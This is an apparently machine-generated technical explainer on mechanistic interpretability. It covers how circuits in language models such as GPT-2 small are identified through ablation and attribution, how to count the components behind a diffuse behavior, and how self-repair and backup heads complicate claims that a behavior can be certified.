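# What Interpretability Can Certify When a Behavior Is Spread Over Many Redundant Parts

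## Background: circuits, ablation and what it means to certify a claim

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design the training process but not the computation it produces, so even they usually cannot say which internal steps lead a language model to a given answer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the work as breaking a network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. The uses they hope for include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting what a model will do in situations nobody has tried.

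Some uses of interpretability need claims that other people can rely on. For example, a company might cite what it found inside a model in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Such claims are hard to make about language models because a behavior often depends on many components, the parts of the network that a researcher can measure or change separately. A behavior is diffuse if many components each contribute a little to it, and redundant if more than one set of components can produce it. What a researcher can certify about such a behavior depends a good deal on how they word the claim and what they did to the model to test it.

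### How a transformer adds up its answer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of this research still uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP block is a small neural network that processes the information at each token separately.

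All of these components pass information to one another through a running sum. At each token position, the model keeps a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) that starts as an encoding of the token. Every head and MLP block takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into logits.

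Because the components only add, the answer splits into contributions. Suppose the right next word is "Mary" and the tempting wrong one is "John". The logit margin is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Write $e$ for the starting vector, $o_c$ for the output of component $c$, and $d$ for the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two names. Then

$$\text{margin} = \langle e, d\rangle + \sum_c \langle o_c, d\rangle .$$

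Layer normalization complicates the split because it rescales the vector just before the unembedding, and the scale depends on the whole sum. The split is exact (up to a constant) only if you keep the scale at its value from that run.

The term $\langle o_c, d\rangle$ is the component's direct effect, which is what it adds to the output apart from its influence on later components. A head in an early layer can have almost no direct effect and still matter a lot, because later heads take its output as part of their input. *Successor Heads* (2023) isolates a head's direct effect by subtracting its output from the stream at the end of the model and adding a replacement, so that no later component is affected. The total effect is the change in the output when the later components recompute with the replacement in place.

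An attribution is any score for how much a component contributes to an output, such as its direct effect. Other attributions use gradients to estimate the total effect, because measuring it takes a separate run of the model for each component. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), for instance, takes the difference in a component's output between two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient of the margin, averaged over steps between the two. Such scores are fast to compute, but they don't agree very well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with a second attribution method on the same tasks and models. The two methods' sets of top components for a single task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. EAP-IG's sets for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Attributions are therefore better treated as a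 way to find candidate components, which should then be checked by intervening on the model.

### Ablation

The usual intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something else to see what changes. The choice of replacement determines what the ablation removes. A component's output on a given input is its average over many inputs plus a deviation specific to that input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros and, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, removes both the average and the deviation. Mean ablation replaces it with the average, so it removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another randomly chosen input, which is a realistic value but carries the wrong information.

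Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a component's average output as a kind of constant, so zero ablation can break things that have little to do with the behavior under study. Mean and resample ablation disrupt the model less, but they leave untouched whatever is the same across the reference inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs at each position the proportion of earlier characters that are an "x". One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection is essential under zero ablation but makes no difference under resample ablation, because the replacement value contains the same positions. Even though the program is known exactly, the question of which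 connections it uses has two correct answers, depending on the type of ablation.

The result of activation patching also depends on its direction. A researcher can run the model on a normal prompt and insert activations from an altered prompt to see what breaks the behavior, or run the altered prompt and insert activations from the normal one to see what restores it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy example to show why the two experiments can disagree. If the output requires both A and B, breaking either one breaks the behavior, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one brings the behavior back, but breaking only one has no effect. The second case is the simplest form of redundancy, and a researcher who removes components one at a time will miss it.

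### The indirect object identification circuit

A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to produce a given behavior. The example researchers return to most often comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the correct continuation, "Mary", is the indirect object. On more than 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

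A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output and found that 26 of its 144 attention heads together carry out something like this procedure.

| Head type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
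| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to produce the same duplication signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass the signal on, so that the name movers give less weight to "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers raise |
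| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name mainly when the name movers are gone |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the margin surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated for most of the loss (a phenomenon called self-repair). Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and report that the margin fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. By either figure, the model does nearly as well without the three heads whose contribution is most visible.

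The circuit's 26 components are all attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left every MLP block in place when they tested it. When they did remove all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit with three tests that later work still uses. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average margin when everything outside a given set of heads is mean-ablated. They computed the averages for ablation over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar while removing the information about which name plays which role.

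A circuit is faithful if it does about as well alone as the whole model does, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full margin, which is why the circuit is often described as 87% faithful.

Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate, however. Imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough. Each is perfectly faithful, and an explanation that mentions only one of them leaves out half of the story. Completeness is meant to catch this. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, deleting $K$ from the circuit and deleting $K$ from the model should have similar results:

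$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small.}$$

In the imagined model, let $K$ be the whole circuit you found. Removing $K$ leaves nothing of your explanation, but the model behaves as before, so the gap is large. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, which gives far too many subsets to test them all. They tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. The circuit failed the hardest version of the test, a greedy search for bad cases, which found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

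Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head $v$, there should be some subset $K$ such that removing $v$ noticeably changes the margin once $K$ has been removed. All 26 heads passed this test, though for some the change was as little as 1% of the full margin.

A comparison in the same paper shows that faithfulness alone doesn't establish that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, but random deletions easily showed that it was incomplete. This may be partly due to an effect that Heimersheim and Nanda describe as an unsolved problem. When a circuit leaves out the components that push against the answer, half of the helpful components can seem to explain the whole behavior.

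The 87% also depends on how the test is run. Miller and colleagues re-ran it with changes that each seem reasonable. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and the median was well over 100% when they kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a higher score than dividing one average by the other. Scores varied greatly between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

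### From a finding to a guarantee

"These heads recover 87% of the margin" is a finding. It describes what happened in one experiment, and a reader who wants to rely on it has to guess at the rest. A guarantee states the behavior, the inputs, the intervention, the size of the error and the assumptions, so that a second party can check it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives this a mathematical form. The quantity to certify is an average,

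$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the declared distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ the declared distribution of interventions, and $Y$ a score between 0 and 1 for how well the explanation did on one test.

Changing any of these changes the claim, sometimes drastically. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a pruned version of a network that recognizes handwritten digits agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each test replaced the values of about a tenth of the retained units with their values on another image. When the tests replaced the values of half the units, agreement fell to 69%. The tolerated error also matters, because the size of a circuit depends on how faithful it has to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that an IOI circuit in an ordinarily trained model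 needs 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90%, and 16,000 to reach 95%.

Wang and colleagues found that the behavior in their own example fails easily on inputs outside the templates. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23% of the time.

With the blanks filled in, the finding is roughly that on sentences from the 15 templates, with all MLP blocks intact and every head outside the circuit set to its average over three-name sentences, the mean margin stays within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. This is much easier to check than "we found the circuit". It still lacks an error bar for the limited number of sentences. It also depends on the margin being a good measure of the behavior, which no amount of sampling can establish.

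### What a person might want certified

The claims people want to make about a model differ greatly in how much they rule out. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | Worded for the IOI example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior is absent | GPT-2 small never prefers the repeated name | A single input on which it does |
| This is the only mechanism | Only the 26 heads can bring the right name to the output | Another set of heads that can |
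| Removing these parts removes the behavior | Without the three name movers, the model cannot pick "Mary" | The behavior survives the removal |
| These parts suffice | The 26 heads still pick "Mary" when the other heads are ablated | The behavior fails when the other heads are ablated |
| This share is explained | The 26 heads account for 87% of the margin | A smaller share, measured against the same total |
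| The error is at most so much | The circuit's average margin is within 0.46 of the model's | A larger gap on the same kind of input |

The ranking is rough, since an error bound proved for every possible input may be worth more than a sufficiency claim based on a few hundred prompts. Still, experiments already cited refute the IOI versions of the claims about absence and removal, while the claims lower in the ranking hold under the conditions of the original tests.

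Two of the stronger claims, that a circuit is specific to its task and that it is the only one, also need more evidence than people usually offer. Performance may drop after an ablation only because the removed parts serve every task. Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt a task about as much as ablating its own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG. Finding one circuit also doesn't show that no others exist. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the same discovery algorithm repeatedly on a copying task and got circuits that differed in structure but performed the same function.

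The claims at the strong end of the list are harder to certify when a behavior is spread over many components. A claim about absence or removal has to account for every small contribution, because components that each look negligible can together produce the behavior. Redundancy adds a further difficulty, since a component that does nothing in the intact model can look exactly like an irrelevant one and still produce the behavior once the usual components are gone.

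## Measuring how many parts carry a behavior

A prediction can seem to depend on a few dozen components of a model or on tens of thousands, even with the same measurements. Some components raise the answer's score, others lower it, and most of these effects cancel. Saying that certain components account for 90% of an answer therefore requires defining what the 90% is a share of.

### Three totals to choose from

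Let $\kappa_i$ be the direct effect of component $i$ on the answer's score. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive effects and $Q$ the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. The net total $N$ is what reaches the output, while the absolute total $A$ ignores signs:

$$N = \sum_i \kappa_i = P - Q, \qquad A = \sum_i |\kappa_i| = P + Q .$$

Counting components against the net means ranking them from the most positive effect down and adding up their effects until the sum reaches $0.9N$. Counting against the absolute total means ranking them by the size of their effects, ignoring sign, and adding up those sizes until the sum reaches $0.9A$. A third option is to count only the positive effects against $P$.

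Suppose that three components contribute +3, +2 and +1, another 200 contribute +0.05 each, and 240 contribute −0.05 each.

| Total | Value | 90% of it | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Positive effects only | 16 | 14.4 | 171 |
| Absolute | 28 | 25.2 | 387 |

Each of the 440 small components is negligible, but together they add up to −2, half the size of the net.

The two components in the net count together contribute 5, which is already 125% of the net total of 4. Adding the rest in order raises the sum to 16, and then the negative components bring it back down to 4. So a net count of two doesn't mean that the other 441 components supply a missing 10%.

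The net count also doesn't reflect effects that cancel. Adding 1,000 more pairs of components with effects of +0.05 and −0.05 leaves it at two but raises the absolute count to 2,187. Adding a single component of −3 instead lowers the net effect to 1 and the net count from two to one, even though the new component strongly opposes the answer. Coverage scores, which give the share of some total that an explanation accounts for, have the same ambiguity.

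Dividing by the net becomes unstable when the net is small. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces credit backward through a model, dividing by a signed sum at every step. When the contributions nearly cancel, a few paths get credit far out of proportion to the output. The paper prevents this by keeping the denominator from falling below 80% of the absolute total. In the example above, the largest component's share would be 75% of the net, but only 13% with this correction.

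### Dozens or thousands

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much the choice of total matters in real models. His baseline is a 12-layer model that he trained on the GPT-2 small architecture. He counts in finer units than heads and MLP blocks: a component is either one MLP neuron or one of the 64 channels in an attention head's output. The baseline has 46,080 of them. Each multiplies a fixed vector $c_u$ by a number $a_u$ that depends on the input, so its direct effect on the logit of token $t$ is

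$$\kappa_u = a_u \langle c_u, d_t \rangle ,$$

where $d_t$ is the direction that raises the logit of $t$ relative to the average token, with the final normalization held at its value from that run.

Oskin studied 115 predictions in which the model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.3. At the median, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net effect. Reaching 90% of the positive effects took 11,974 components, and reaching 90% of the absolute total took 23,971, or about half the model. The negative effects added up to about 20 times the net effect, so the positive effects must add up to about 21 times the net effect. The 53 components therefore supply only around 4% of the total positive effect.

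A list of contributions doesn't show what happens when components are missing, so Oskin also removed components at the position of the prediction, starting with the largest contributor, until the predicted token changed. This took a median of 13 components, excluding the 27% of predictions that never changed however many of the top contributors he removed. Removing the same number at random rarely changed the prediction. In the four models he checked for this, removing more components brought the original prediction back on 11% to 28% of predictions. When he removed the top contributors, the logit fell by only about half of what they had contributed, because the remaining components changed their outputs.

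Finally, he searched for small sets of components that still produced the same token when he set every other component at that position to zero. The median size was eight. Eight components chosen at random never reproduced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so only 7% of the time. He excluded the 12% of predictions that stayed the same with no components kept. The sets aren't unique. When he started the search from random components, it succeeded about as often, and a fifth of the time the new set shared no members with the original. The search also requires the target token in advance and may not find the smallest set.

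Oskin tested twelve models from other developers, and the gap between the counts appeared in all of them. The net count ranged from 31 to 330 and the absolute count from 3,291 to 210,394. The table shows the baseline and six of the twelve.

| Model | 90% of net | 90% of absolute total | Removal changes the token | Enough to produce the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's baseline | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
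| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

The smallest numbers in the last column warrant some caution because they cover only the predictions on which the search succeeded. For Qwen2.5 7B, it succeeded on 32 out of 60.

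Oskin acknowledges several limits of these counts. They measure only direct effects, so they miss components that act entirely through later ones. When he traced the 53 components' own inputs back through the baseline, the set grew to 736. The result also depends on the unit counted, since using whole attention heads instead of channels cuts the 53 to 24 and raises attention's share of the set from 27% to 45%. Measuring direct effects also favors late layers, which write more directly to the output. Finally, the figures are for confident predictions, which depend on fewer components than uncertain ones.

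### What small parts do together

When researchers test components one at a time, they usually find a few large effects and many tiny ones. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct for its effect on whether the model produces a forbidden word. Most heads had almost no effect, while a few raised or lowered the score by up to 4 logits. The paper concludes that a small number of specialized components produce the behavior. That may be right, but tests of single heads can't rule out that many weak heads matter together.

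In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found a behavior spread over many attention heads in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model a dozen example sentences labeled with invented words such as "foo" and "bar", then a new sentence to label. About 90 heads, which they call readers, look up the label that goes with the new sentence's class. Removing any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, equal to a factor of about 2.7.) Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by only 0.02.

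The model needs many heads here because each one has a weak output. No head writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least

$$\lceil 1.3 / 0.2 \rceil = 7$$

heads. In practice it uses more. When Gao and Gao replaced the new sentence with one of the other class, the margin swung by 1.33 nats. Fourteen heads carried half of the direct change, and 46 carried 80% of it.

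This experiment also shows that direct effect can understate a part's role. The readers directly wrote 0.36 nats of the swing, or about a quarter, but 60% of the effect passed through them, because heads in the last layers copy what the readers have collected. A ranking by direct effect would put those later heads at the top, even though the readers do the lookup.

### Is the opposing mass only housekeeping?

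Oskin argues that the net is the right total because the effects that cancel have little to do with the prediction. He sees them as a side effect of moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organized. If he is right, you can leave them out of an explanation.

He tested this on positions where one plausible token had lost to another. If some components specifically suppress the losing token, its ratio of negative to positive effects should be higher than that of other tokens, but it wasn't. In the baseline, the ratio was 0.96 for the losing token, 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. Removing the eight components with the strongest negative effects on the losing token raised its logit by only 0.3. The five other models he tested this way also showed no sign of suppression specific to the losing token.

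A second piece of evidence is that much of what a layer does is the same whichever token comes next. A fixed linear map, applied to the vector that enters a layer, accounted for 74% of what a typical layer of the baseline adds. When Oskin replaced a layer with its map, the model still predicted the same token 92% of the time. This supports the housekeeping view less than it might seem to, because the maps carry some information about the answer. When maps replaced all the components, the model still produced the right token on a quarter of predictions.

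Other studies have found opposing components that clearly help with a task. Gao and Gao identified 24 heads that push against whichever label came last in the prompt. Removing these "brakes" raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. But removing the brakes also left the model biased toward the most recent label, which the brakes normally correct. An explanation that treated them as housekeeping would fail to predict how the model responds to reordered examples. Such heads are counterweights, since they already oppose other heads in the intact model. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are another example.

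Studies of negation give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified five heads in Gemma 3-12B that help suppress the original answer when a prompt is negated. Resetting their outputs to the values from the prompt without negation undid 21.4% of the change in preference between the two answers, compared with 2.1% for random heads. The contrast was weaker in the smaller Gemma 3-4B, at 29.5% against 12.0%. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found suppression by attention in the middle layers, but concluded that building up the new answer contributes more.

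These findings don't necessarily contradict Oskin's. He looked at the combined opposition from tens of thousands of neurons and channels on ordinary text. The brakes are 24 of 1,152 heads, and Gao and Gao found them by removing heads on one task. Most opposing mass could easily be aimed at nothing in particular while a small part of it is essential to some behaviors.

Whether a part counts as opposing the behavior also depends on the score. Oskin splits up the logit of a single token, while most circuit studies use the margin between two tokens' logits. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found, in each of three model sizes, a head that helps with the IOI task mainly by lowering the logit of the repeated name. This counts as a large positive contribution to the margin, but it wouldn't show up at all in the logit of the correct name alone.

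Oskin's own results also show that a very low net count can be an artifact. In one of the five baseline models that trained successfully, the net count fell to one or two components, though the model was as confident as the others. Four attention channels in an early layer wrote large, almost constant values at every position, and these dominated the signed sum. When Oskin subtracted each component's average output, the count went back up to 94.

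For the other result, he kept only the components that his accounting had selected. The prediction survived 33% of the time when he set everything else to zero, 5% when he set it to its average value, and 3% when he used values from other inputs. Zeroing gives the highest figure partly because it removes opposing effects that the selected components would otherwise have to overcome. The small sets from his search depend less on the replacement values. A version of the search that used the output of the linear maps found sets with a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when it used zeros.

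Overall, the evidence supports using the net to find the components that contribute most to an answer, but not ignoring the others when predicting how the model will behave if someone changes the prompt or removes a component.

### Which parts recur, and which belong to one task

The counts so far have mostly been for single predictions. A claim about a behavior has to cover many inputs, and the same components may not be involved each time. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a question about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

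For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components by attribution as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They then computed two measures. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. They repeated the analysis at two levels of detail and with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to conserve credit from layer to layer.

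| Unit | Attribution method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from one input to the next but are barely specific to their task, since ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task but hardly recur. The contrast holds with both zero and mean ablation. With mean ablation, the gaps in damage between a task's own circuit and another task's were 1.6 and 6.9 points for the larger units and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

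The size of the units explains a lot of this. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. On addition, the average EAP-IG circuit had 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. A circuit that contains nearly every MLP block will recur on every input, and ablating it will damage every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared were MLP blocks.

The low reuse of neurons fits Oskin's results. In the eleven outside models where he checked this, 71% to 82% of the components that helped carry any prediction in his sample helped carry only one.

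When few parts are reused across a task's examples, the task's circuit can miss the parts that produce the behavior. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B using features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-describes a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Ablating the 256 features that IOI examples shared did not change accuracy, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. Looking only at the shared features would therefore have led you to certify the wrong parts.

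Features didn't resolve the trade-off in general either. On that model, they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, although circuits contained about a tenth as many features as neurons. Li and Subramani didn't test larger models or multi-step tasks, so the pattern may not hold there.

### Different methods find different parts

The two attribution methods led to the same broad conclusions, even though they picked out largely different components. Their component scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For neurons, their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, even lower than for heads and MLP blocks.

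The choice of method can even change which kind of component appears to carry the behavior. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, attention heads made up 5% of the EAP-IG circuit and 81% of the RelP circuit. A researcher could reasonably attribute the behavior to MLP blocks after using only EAP-IG, or to attention after using only RelP.

Ablation gives some basis for choosing between them. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set containing the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. Averaged over tasks and models, ablating the EAP-IG circuits removed 56% more of the original accuracy than ablating the random sets did. For RelP, the difference was 11%. EAP-IG therefore found components that the models depend on more, but the specificity gap shows that the models depend on these components for nearly everything.

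A poor ranking can also make a behavior look more diffuse than it is. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer that does symbolic regression (finding a formula that fits a set of data). The study ranked components by the effect of patching each one alone, then restored them in that order to a fully patched model. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and recovering the model's performance took almost all of the components. That count depends on the ranking as much as on the model. A count from any one method is best read as the number of parts that method needed, since a better method might need fewer.

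### What to record with a count

Anyone who reports how many parts carry a behavior should record four things before basing further claims on that number. The table's last column lists them for Oskin's figure of 53.

| Record | What to state | Oskin's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one component, and how many the model has | MLP neurons and attention channels, 46,080 in all |
| Denominator | Which total, which threshold, and the score that was split up | 90% of the net, for the logit of one token |
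| Attribution method | How components get credit, and whether indirect effects count | Direct effect only |
| Inputs | Which prompts and positions, and any filter on them | 115 predictions with a probability of at least 0.3, one position each |

Reporting the positive and negative totals separately also helps, because readers can then work out the net and absolute totals and see how much opposing effect the count leaves out. If the claim is about a task rather than a single prediction, the record should include how often the same components recur across inputs and how much ablating another task's circuit damages performance on this one.

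## Finding the parts that take over when others are removed

A count of the components that carry a behavior describes the model as it normally runs. When a researcher ablates some of them, later components receive different inputs, and their outputs often change in ways that partly offset the damage. This effect, called self-repair, makes the ablated components look less important than they are and can hide the components that compensate. Anyone who claims that removing certain parts removes a behavior therefore has to check for self-repair.

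### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes. The first, $\Delta\text{logit}$, is how much the logit of the correct next token changes when they ablate a head. The second, $\Delta\text{DE}$, is how much the head's own direct effect on that logit changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

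If nothing later in the model responded, the two changes would be equal and the self-repair would be zero. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its replacement has none, so $\Delta\text{DE} = -0.5$. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the model made up 60% of the loss.

The IOI circuit gives a more extreme case. According to Gong and colleagues, the three name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, but ablating them lowers it by only 0.28. Self-repair makes up the other 2.24, or 89% of their direct contribution.

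The result can also be negative. If a head supports the answer and removing it lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect, later components relied on the head and do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. The formula gives only the net effect of repair and breakage, so a self-repair of zero may mean that no later component responded or that the two canceled.

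### From backup heads to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues found backup heads on a single task in a small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one attention layer, using 15 other prompts, and measured how much each layer contributed to the top token's logit. In their main example, ablating the attention in layer 18 substantially raised the contribution of the attention in layer 20, while the other attention layers barely changed. The compensation was only partial. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

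The finding was surprising partly because DeepMind had trained the model without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favors networks with backup parts. The redundancy in this model must therefore have some other cause.

McGrath and colleagues also saw a second kind of compensation. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the top token's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. This added to the recovery from the one layer whose positive contribution had grown. The researchers described these examples as largely anecdotal.

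Rushing and Nanda tested how general the effect is by resample-ablating individual heads in models of several families and sizes. They used ordinary text from the models' training data instead of chosen prompts, with a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, self-repair could restore almost nothing on one token and overcompensate on another, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

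They did find two contributors. One is a sparse set of MLP neurons that erase part of what earlier components wrote. When an earlier component is removed, these neurons have less to erase. The neurons that do this vary by prompt. The other is layer normalization, which isn't a backup in the ordinary sense.

### Repair without a backup

Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. A head that agrees with the rest of the model makes the stream longer. Ablating the head shortens the stream, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number, and the surviving contributions grow. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, then

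$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

A small change in the divisor can have a large effect because it rescales the whole logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. This is close to the drop of 0.2 in the first example, but here no component has taken over anything.

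Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Overall, they suggest that normalization may account for 30% of the repair of direct effects.

### Conditional co-ablation

These measurements show how much repair happened but not which components are responsible. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, searches for components whose importance grows once a given set is gone. The researcher has to supply that set, called the primary set. For IOI, it is the three name movers. The procedure has five steps:

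1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each remaining head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head again and record the further change.
5. Score each head by the size of the change in step 4 minus the size of the change in step 2.

Write $z_0$ for the intact logits and $z_M$ for the logits when the heads in $M$ are ablated. The score of head $u$, given the primary set $S$, is

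$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}).$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the average over prompts of the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. It excludes shifts that are the same for every token, which the softmax cancels anyway. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

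The subtraction removes the importance a head already had, so a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. Scoring the 141 heads outside the primary set takes 284 evaluations of the model on the prompts and requires no gradients.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking recovers the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best attribution method applied to the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring importance only after removing the name movers, without the subtraction, gave 0.758. Even with conditional co-ablation, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups.

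The growth also depends on which heads are missing. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. When they used these as the primary sets, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

Ablating the heads in groups shows the redundancy directly. The table gives the fall in the margin from its intact value of 2.57.

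| Heads ablated | Sum of the separate falls | Fall when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the parts within either group together does slightly less damage than the sum of their separate effects, so neither group looks redundant by itself. Ablating both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum.

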